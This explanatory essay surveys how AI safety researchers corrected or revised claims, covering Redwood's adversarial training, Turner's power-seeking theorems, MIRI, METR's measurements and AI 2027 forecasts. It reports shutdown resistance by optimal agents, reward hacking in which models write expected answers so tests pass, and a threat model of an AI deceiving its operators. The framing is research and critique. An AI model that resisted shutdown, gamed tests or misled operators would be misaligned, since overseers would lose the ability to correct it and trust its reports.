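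Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used injuries in fan fiction as a harmless stand-in for disasters. Given three sentences of a story, their system had to add a fourth that didn't introduce an injury. One language model proposed sentences. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded those with a probability above a cutoff. The team set the cutoff at about 0.2%, so low that the system discarded more than half of the proposals. Human raters still liked the remaining sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

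Contractors then tried to describe injuries in ways that the classifier would miss. At first they worked by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased their successful examples. Later they used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The team retrained the classifier on nearly 19,000 examples from these attacks.

Redwood announced the results in a forum post in May 2022. On ordinary stories, the filter let an injury through about 0.003% of the time even before adversarial training. After the training, contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. Redwood called the classifiers significantly harder to break and described the work as progress toward techniques that might make deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, substantially less likely.

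A commenter who had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude asked whether the project had worked, since a doubling seemed close to no improvement. One of the authors replied that the defense had made real progress but that he had hoped for more. He guessed that someone without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear failure.

Another commenter questioned a comparison that made the attack tool look about 1,000 times cheaper than the alternative. The alternative was to label random sentences until an injury turned up, at a cost of about $10,000. But a person who was trying to fool the classifier would find a failure much faster than that, with or without the tool. The authors agreed and ran the missing comparison. The final version of the paper gives the average times, with 95% confidence intervals:

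| Minutes to find one failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

The tool made contractors somewhat less than twice as fast at finding failures, which were mostly mild. An author had guessed in the comments that it made them about ten times as fast.

### "Too positive"

In a second post, published in September 2022, the team wrote that it had aimed to build a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, which would have been the first demonstration of its kind, but that the project "fell well short of that target". Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on randomly chosen stories. In the final paper, the classifier misses two injuries out of 2,447 both before and after the training. The team also thought that "the tone of our original blog post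 was too positive", and said it regretted giving a misleading impression.

Two tests run after the first version of the paper had made the result look weaker. In one, the researchers gave the classifier tool-assisted rewrites held back from training. Ziegler and colleagues report that human labelers had marked about two-thirds of these as injurious, but with an ordinary cutoff of 50%, the classifier judged more than 99% harmless. The working filter used a cutoff hundreds of times stricter, so it would have blocked more of them. Still, the test shows that the classifier had barely learned to recognize the kind of text it had just trained on. The team blamed a small model and too few adversarial examples.

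In the other test, a team member used the tool to look for a blatant failure and, in about 40 minutes, found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% probability of being an injury, which was low enough to pass. The team member could write both the sentence and the story leading up to it, so the language model might never have proposed that sentence. Still, the contractors' failures had mostly been borderline, such as a hint that somebody had been hurt the day before, and the paper had reported that failures became less severe with training. That finding rested on one researcher's blind ratings of ten examples per classifier. It covered only failures that contractors happened to submit, and a more determined attacker could find more severe ones.

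The team wrote that it hadn't demonstrated a negative result about adversarial training either, because its own choices might explain the failure. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which encouraged examples with ambiguous injuries. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tools, so contractors could reuse the same trick many times. Some of the measured improvement may have come from the classifier learning to spot the style of the attacks.

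The task also turned out to be a poor model of the original worry. A classifier that can't interpret a sentence will miss the injury in it, regardless of the goal it learned in training. Redwood was concerned about disasters that would require skill to cause, such as a model breaking into a data center and feeding its operators false information. Using a bigger model would have improved results on the fan fiction, but researchers wouldn't have learned much about preventing such disasters.

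A reader asked why the team was stopping if it knew what to fix. One author answered that the fixes would mean starting over, and that the team would learn faster from simpler tasks that could be checked automatically. The team remained enthusiastic about adversarial training in general.

Redwood left the first post up and added a notice at the top linking to the second. It added another note halfway down, beside some conceptual arguments, saying it no longer fully stood by them. In the final abstract, Redwood describes the gain as a doubling of the time contractors need and limits it to the kinds of attack used in training. Readers praised the team for the correction, which changed hardly any of the original measurements and mainly corrected the impression they gave.

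### Turner's power-seeking theorem

Since at least 2008, some researchers have argued that an AI system with almost any goal would find it useful to gain power and avoid being switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Skeptics replied that these researchers were projecting human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the dispute with mathematics. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

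Suppose a robot can let its owner switch it off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in one of three rooms. It cares only about its average reward over the long run, so only its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, or three-quarters.

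The proof takes any assignment in which being switched off is best and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for the first room, which makes staying on best. Every assignment that favors shutdown has its own partner that favors staying on, so shutdown can't be best in more than half of them, whatever the four rewards are. The theorem in the original paper guarantees only that staying on is best in at least half. With three rooms, each assignment that favors shutdown has three such partners, which raises the guarantee to three-quarters. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved this stronger result for a similar small world. They added that in a world as large as the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

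The paper also defines power, as the best average reward an agent can expect from a given position when its reward function is still unknown. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the expected value of the best of $n$ options is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The robot's power is 1/2 once it is off and 3/4 while it can still choose among the rooms. Staying on gives the robot more power and is also usually optimal, but the two don't always go together. The paper includes a small world in which the position with more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

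In a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, Turner and colleagues listed several limits of their theorems. The theorems assume that the agent sees all of a finite world and acts optimally, which learned policies rarely do. In the main text, the researchers warned that the theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. But they also wrote that agents of the kind they studied would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

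Turner argued more boldly in a forum post about the same work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Markov decision processes, the type of model the theorem uses). He answered the objection that developers don't choose reward functions at random with an analogy. If typing random strings usually made a computer explode, he wrote, nobody would start typing a thesis on it until they understood why.

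Some readers objected that Turner's paper claimed too much. One described a row of five states in which an agent could wait or move forward but never go back, with shutdown at the end. Waiting at the start preserves the most options, but moving on is optimal for most reward functions because the best state probably lies ahead. The reader thought the abstract gave no simple way to tell which worlds the theorem covers, and advised people not to cite the paper as proof of a core argument about AI risk. Turner agreed that the paper should explain the theorem's conditions more clearly, but refused to add more caveats because he had already hedged more than most authors do.

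### Why Turner changed his mind

The correction came from a different direction. In July 2022 Turner published an essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which disputes the usual picture of what reward does. In one of the simplest training algorithms, REINFORCE, the computer changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

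$\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, and the last part of the formula is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The constant $\alpha$ sets the step size and the reward $R$ multiplies it, so a reward of 2 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with steps twice as large. The formula doesn't require the network to represent the reward or care about it.

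A network that is rewarded whenever it eats pizza might come to pursue pizza. In the essay, Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward, and argues that training need not produce such an agent.

This matters because the theorem counts reward functions. In the robot example, most ways of assigning rewards favor staying on. To conclude that most trained robots will resist shutdown, a researcher must also assume that training on a reward function produces a robot that maximizes it. The theorem concerns behavior, so an optimal robot would stay on whatever its motives. But training seldom finds an optimal policy, and a robot's first real chance to prevent its own shutdown may look nothing like its training.

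On May 16, 2023, nearly ten months after the essay, Turner put a notice above the forum post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that the post gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of reward and that he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had absorbed the essay first. The post remains below the notice. He has said he also added disclaimers about reward to the paper, which made the updated version "at least passable". At the time of his one-year review of the post, he was still excited about the work and had spent several hundred more hours extending it.

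In the 2023 notice, Turner referred readers to his follow-up paper with Tadepalli for a more realistic treatment. That paper does not require agents to act optimally. It requires only a decision procedure that people can redirect toward different outcomes by changing some setting, such as the goal they give it. Turner thought this paper had a chance of applying to real systems, but he had been reluctant to promote it because he feared spreading the same misconception.

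Turner was harsher in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which he published in March 2024 and based on a memo for a retreat. In a footnote he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names both papers as examples. He also writes that the idea of AI as a reward maximizer led him to misdirect thousands of hours. Readers of the 2023 notice alone would learn that the second paper was an improvement, but not that Turner later put it in the same category as the first.

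The essay quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that explains what is wrong with such counting. When a network learns to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of examples, almost every mathematical function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to all other sums. Counting functions would therefore lead one to predict that the network fails on new sums. In practice it succeeds, because training favors some functions over others. Similarly, the share of possible reward functions that favor staying on is weak evidence about the systems developers will produce.

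Turner hasn't withdrawn the mathematics. He has said he is proud of the first paper and thinks it was well written within its scope. He also considered the second informative about systems that really choose actions for their outcomes. In the 2024 essay, he still lists dangers that worry him, including people deliberately turning AI models into agents and giving them large projects. He disputes a particular route to disaster, in which ordinary training produces a scheming system that nobody asked for.

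### Critics of the theorem and of the correction

Turner told readers he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. One reader, who worked with researchers at DeepMind, disagreed and said the paper had been useful for explaining the problem to machine-learning experts, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than older essays. If Turner's later view is right, that formality helped persuade people of a conclusion that the theorem didn't support.

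David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, arrived at a similar verdict by another path. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenged a range of such theorems, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Such agents will probably pursue power.
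3. They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

A result about power-seeking would support predictions of catastrophe only if it showed that an agent would disempower others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, a robot that prefers a room to being switched off takes nothing from anyone. Turner and his co-authors had conceded part of this in their paper, writing that they did not yet understand when power-seeking would disempower others.

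The bank example is less damaging than it looks, because in the theorem's model a reward function includes everything the agent values. An agent with scruples about robbery would have a reward function that penalizes it. A randomly chosen reward function would probably include no such penalty, so the disagreement is about how closely trained systems resemble agents with random reward functions. Thorstad argues that modern language models already understand morality well enough to avoid crude mistakes. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task, but it shows that the model can recognize the conflict.

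According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disputed Turner's view of reward, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do pursue it. Some systems, for example, learn a model of the world and use it to search for high-reward plans. In September 2023 Turner added a note to his essay limiting its argument to "model-free policy gradient" training, which adjusts a network directly and doesn't build such a planner. The correction therefore doesn't rule out reward-seeking in other kinds of algorithms.

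Readers also asked Turner whether later models had proved him wrong by "reward hacking", such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. He answered that these models had found an unintended way to complete the task, which is different from seeking reward for its own sake. The distinction follows from the essay's definition, but either behavior can leave a company with software that doesn't work.

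### A public list of mistakes

Turner keeps a list of his mistakes on his website, modeled on one by the blogger Scott Alexander, who started his to help readers judge his credibility. In the first entry, which is about reward, Turner repeats that he spent thousands of hours on the theorems. Another entry is about the 2024 US presidential election. At one point before the polls closed, he put the chance of a Democratic win at 80%, partly because he believed high turnout had historically helped the party. When he looked for a source to support this, he found little correlation between turnout and the party's success.

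An entry dated January 30, 2025, concerns steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. In 2023, Turner had thought of a model as having several modes, including a truthful one that might not always be fully active. If so, a steering vector should be able to strengthen that mode and make the model more truthful in general.

His team trained such vectors for two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 model, Flash and Pro. The vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA by more than 10% and did little harm to the models' other abilities. Then Google updated the models, and writing a better prompt became much more effective. The vectors no longer beat the prompts, and the team ended the project.

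This is a negative result and an update, and a correction only in a loose sense. The early gains were real for the first models, but a stronger baseline removed the reason to use the method. Turner considers the result slight evidence against his theory of how models work and says he isn't sure how to update his beliefs. He still thinks steering vectors have uses, but raising benchmark scores doesn't seem to be one of them.

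The entry is unusual because Turner describes how he came to accept that he was wrong, which outsiders could not have learned from the results alone. As the results showed the vectors' advantage dropping, he noticed himself looking for excuses. He asked himself what hurt most and realized that he was about to lose a bet, which had made the results harder to accept. So he made himself say, "I guess I was wrong to be excited about this particular research direction", and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had been closer to the truth. He writes that the rest was easier after that.

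### MIRI and the failure of unpublished work

MIRI, one of the oldest AI alignment organizations, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Its leaders worried that some results might help others build dangerous AI sooner, and they wanted researchers to be free to think without judging whether each idea was safe to publish. MIRI described its new research directions only in broad terms.

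In its year-end update of December 2020, MIRI reported that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about this work. Nate Soares, then its executive director, had been most excited about an attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods behind modern neural networks. He said this project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Slow progress was part of the reason, since they thought there might be little time left.

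Donors and prospective employees could learn from the statement that the people who knew the work best, and who had asked others to fund it without seeing it, no longer thought it was the best use of their time. They had little to gain by exaggerating the failure, so their general verdict is credible. The statement also made outsiders less likely to keep assuming that MIRI had a promising private solution.

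Other researchers could learn much less, because they can't tell from the news that a private project has failed whether the team carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the approach was mistaken. If the team had made mistakes, another group might succeed with the same ideas, but if the approach was wrong, nobody should repeat it. To work out which had happened, an outsider would need to know what MIRI had tried, where it got stuck and what it had expected to happen by then.

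Redwood's team was unsure why its project had fallen short, but it had published its methods, data and model weights, so readers could look for an explanation themselves. One commenter tried the exploding-eyes sentence on GPT-3 and found that the model usually identified the injury when prompted to work through the text step by step, though one of the authors pointed out that the sentence had been written to fool a different model. MIRI's readers had nothing comparable to test, and the institute had no published result to mark as wrong. Its statement was therefore an update about a negative result that outsiders could not examine.

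Secrecy may still have been the right choice. If the private work contained ideas that could speed up dangerous AI, a detailed account of its failure might reveal them. But without such an account, another group could spend years on the same failed approach without knowing that MIRI had already tried it.

### From cases to rates

These accounts are good evidence of motives, timing and wording, which help a reader decide what an author still believes, but they are poor evidence of how common self-correction is. People know about Redwood, Turner and MIRI because each published an account. Researchers who quietly lose faith in a result, or never check whether an old claim held up, leave no such record. Even Turner's list contains only the mistakes he noticed and considered important enough to include. Estimating a rate would require choosing a set of claims without knowing how they had turned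 out, then finding out which had failed and what their authors said afterward.

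## Revised measurements and forecasts

Turner's theorem stayed the same when he changed his mind about power-seeking, but a researcher who changes their mind about a numerical claim gives a different number. The new figure alone doesn't show whether someone found an error in the old one, collected new data, or changed a judgment that went into it. Some of the field's most quoted numbers, on how fast AI is improving and how dangerous it may be, have changed for all of these reasons, sometimes in a single announcement.

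### A trial that became harder to repeat

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In 2025 it ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

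The first trial tested AI tools in use from February to June 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) published the raw results in February 2026. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR warned that these figures were probably unreliable estimates of the real effect.

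The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. If AI cuts two of them to two hours and doesn't help with the rest, it reduces the total from 100 hours to 84. But if the developer holds those two back, the trial would show no effect.

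METR cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. One participant never completed a task for which METR had prohibited AI.

METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its new estimates were probably too low. But it considered the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. The argument that the estimates were too low assumes that developers know roughly which tasks AI speeds up. They had misjudged the average effect in the first trial, though they could still have been right about which tasks gained the most. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analyst deliberately chose values that favored large speedups, to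 see how much selection might have lowered the estimates, and got an overall speedup of 20%.

METR said it was redesigning the study. It considered running a shorter, more intensive experiment, possibly with higher pay, or setting the tasks itself so that developers couldn't hold any back. It also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but expected even more people to refuse.

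The 19% figure has not been corrected and remains METR's estimate for those developers and tools. In the February post, METR reports new data from a later period and warns that the method no longer works well.

### New tasks for the time horizon

METR's best-known number is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled human needs, however long the model takes. METR has each model attempt every task in a collection several times, then fits this curve to the results:

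$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$. The fit gives each model its own $h$ and $\beta$. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with $h$ = 12 hours and $\beta$ = 0.6 has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 71 minutes.

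In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates, based on 228 tasks instead of 170.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
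| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend since 2023 became steeper. All three reasons for a revision contributed to the new figures. METR added 73 tasks, which is new data. It removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors. It had no rigid rule for which tasks to include, so the choice was partly a judgment. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measured a slightly different quantity.

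The change helped most with long tasks, which rose in number from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest.

### A mistake in the curve

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting program. The program should have chosen the curve that best fit the data. Instead, it maximized $10 \times \text{fit} - \beta^2$, which penalizes steep slopes (regularization), so all the curves came out slightly too flat.

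A curve that is too flat has a large effect on a strong model's estimated horizon. The collection had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the best models passed so many of them that there was little data on where their success rate fell to half. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is longer. According to METR (2026), fixing the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would turn 10 hours into 8. The mistake had tended to make weak models' horizons too short.

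After finding one clear mistake, METR looked for more by checking how much other reasonable choices would change its estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Counting only METR's unpublished tasks lowered this to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Fitting other curve shapes lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Allowing for errors in the human times lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 by about 25–40%, though METR was very unsure of that adjustment.

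Most of these alternatives stayed inside the published confidence interval, which for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The acknowledged mistake therefore shifted the estimate by much less than its existing uncertainty, and by less than January's change of tasks shifted the estimate for GPT-5, even though nobody would call the older GPT-5 figure a mistake.

Later analyses by outsiders support the growth rate more than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. Counting humans' failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, whereas most of METR's own checks lowered them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying the horizon by a given factor always represents the same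 amount of progress. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The models soon became too capable for the test, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned in the rest of the title that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

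Forecasters who relied on the trend had to revise too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours. In response, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative, ten months before the end of the forecast period. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and noted its very wide confidence interval.

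### How AI 2027 arrived at a date

METR's trend was also an input to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. A supplement, the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

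The simpler of its two methods worked as follows:

1. Start from the task length at which the best AI succeeds 80% of the time, about 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Choose the length at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Eli Lifland chose ten years.
3. Extend the trend until it reaches that length. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about equal weight to steady doubling and to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
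4. Add a few months for the coder to become cheap, then shorten the total, because AI would already be speeding up AI research along the way.

The forecasters ran the first method many times on a computer, drawing inputs from ranges they had chosen, to get a spread of dates. For the second method, they predicted when AI would master a benchmark of research engineering, then added time for the abilities it would still lack. The forecasts gave 2027 a substantial chance.

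The superexponential curve became the most disputed assumption. If $T$ is the length of the first doubling and each one is shorter by a fraction $a$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T \times \frac{1 - (1-a)^n}{a}$$

With 2,000 working hours in a year, going from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes about 10 doublings, and going to ten years takes about 16.3. Without the adjustments in step 4, the waiting times in months are:

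| Each doubling shorter by | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work | To any length at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (steady) | 45 | 73 | No limit |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% (the model's choice) | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

On Lifland's threshold, moving from steady doubling to the 10% curve brings the date forward by three years. The two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which shifts the date by 28 months with steady doubling but only 8 months on the 10% curve. The shift is smaller because, as the last column shows, doublings on any curve of this kind get so short that the horizon becomes infinite after a fixed time, and no threshold can delay the date beyond that.

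### titotal's objections

In June 2025 the forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal pointed out that the model would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even if today's AI could handle only tasks lasting a nanosecond. By the formula above, starting from 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes would delay the ten-year threshold by only eight months.

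titotal accepted that a formula can break down eventually and still be a useful approximation for a while, but wanted strong evidence for this one and found little. The code treated the 10% as certain, although few numbers affected the result more. The starting horizon also had no range of uncertainty, even though METR's own chart had wide error bars.

The forecasters had offered several arguments for accelerating growth. One was that an AI able to do every task a human can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This supports some kind of acceleration eventually, but not an acceleration of 10% per doubling starting in 2025. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, partly because AI learns from examples, and people have written far fewer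 examples of year-long projects than of short tasks.

A third argument was wrong. The forecasters noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training and thought this made growth look slower than it was. titotal showed that it made growth look faster. If a company finished one model 7 months before release and the next only 1 month before, models released two years apart were finished two and a half years apart. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

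Lifland also checked the critique for factual errors before publication and promised several changes to the write-up. He had already published a revised model on June 8, which treated the 10% as uncertain and moved his dates noticeably but not much later. titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland disagreed about method. The forecasters defended publishing the best available model, even with serious flaws, because others could then see their reasoning and improve on it. For example, titotal could test the assumption only because the code was public.

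The objections undermine the reasons for the early date, but they don't imply a later one. Some of the model's inputs also held up well. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at 4 months, slightly shorter than the model's 4.5.

### Dates that moved in both directions

On November 22, 2025, *AI 2027* added a note at the top saying that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, may still think the event is more likely to come after 2030 than before. The note clarifies the original estimates and doesn't change them.

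The AI Futures Project's replacement model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. This was mainly a changed judgment about how to model progress.

The new model used a slightly different milestone, the "Automated Coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. By April 2026 it had moved to mid-2028, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) listed the reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to METR's version 1.1, added newly tested models, and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, had also lowered the required horizon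 from three years of work to one. This last change is purely a judgment, and at four months per doubling it removes about six months, roughly a third of the total shift.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a second approach, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that didn't depend on time horizons. They estimated how much AI speeds up programmers and assumed that the gain beyond 1x doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the speedup from an Automated Coder at 20x. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so his estimates put the Automated Coder in May 2028. He used METR's second developer trial to set a rough lower bound of 1.04x on the current speedup. Anthropic employees had reported 4x in a survey, but METR's first trial showed that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds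 them up.

After weighing all their methods, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 for the Automated Coder, Brendan Halstead gave January 2029, and Lifland gave January 2030. The three co-authored the same model, but their medians differed by more than two years, which is more than Kokotajlo's own median had moved since winter.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its authors' scenario with events and found in February that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A later note in the same post raised this to about 75%, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

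In November their forecasts moved much further. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

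This milestone requires AI to replace a company's researchers as well as its programmers, so the new dates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for coding. The revision came mostly from new data, but the authors also treated their surprise as a sign that the model was wrong. They listed possible faults but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion about which fault was responsible.

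Outsiders also can't easily check the evidence behind the largest revision of 2026, whereas titotal could rerun the 2025 model on a home computer. METR had extensive access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions, and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

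### A note in an abstract

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made public in April 2021, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

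The six probabilities are, in order, the chances that (1) people can build advanced AI systems able to plan and act, (2) they have strong incentives to do so, (3) safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, (4) some unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways, (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity loses control, and (6) the loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

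The abstract still gives the result as about 5%, followed by a parenthetical update from May 2022 in which Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. This is a changed judgment, and Carlsmith didn't present the old figure as a miscalculation. But the update gives no reasons and no new values for the six steps. Raising the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems to 80% would double the total, and so would smaller increases in several steps, so a reader who disagrees with the new number can't tell which step to dispute.

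### Where readers find the new number

| Revision | Reason | How the authors displayed it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developer trial | New data | A new post giving the old and new results together |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | New tasks, repairs and choice of tasks | Replaced figures, with version 1.0 still available and a post comparing the two |
| METR's curve fitting | Error | Replaced figures and a changelog entry, with an explanation 17 days later |
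| *AI 2027* medians | Clarification | A dated note on the original page |
| Later coding forecasts | New data and judgment | A new post each time |
| Carlsmith's estimate | Judgment | A dated note beside the old figure |

Replacing a figure gives anyone who consults the page the current number, but people who quoted the old one need to know it has changed. The changelog on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the March correction in one line, as a "regularization mistake that affected our measurements". The entry omits the direction and size of the change, so a reader has to find the later post to learn that recent horizons had been up to a quarter too long.

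New posts have room to explain changes, and the AI Futures Project's posts do so in more detail than any of the notes. But new posts mostly reach people who already follow their writers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published in October, still led with Kokotajlo's date from January.

Anyone who looks up Carlsmith's report will see his note, because it is in the abstract next to the number it revises. But notes can go out of date. The one on *AI 2027* links to the authors' "latest forecasts", and that link still led to a set from January 2026 after they had published newer ones.

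## How much attention corrections get compared with the original claims

Studies of other sciences suggest that corrections do little to reduce a claim's influence. In the few cases that can be compared in alignment research, forum readers gave corrections 60–100% as many points as the original claims. Corrections seem much less likely to reach people who know the claims only from academic papers or the news.

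### Failed replications and retractions in other sciences

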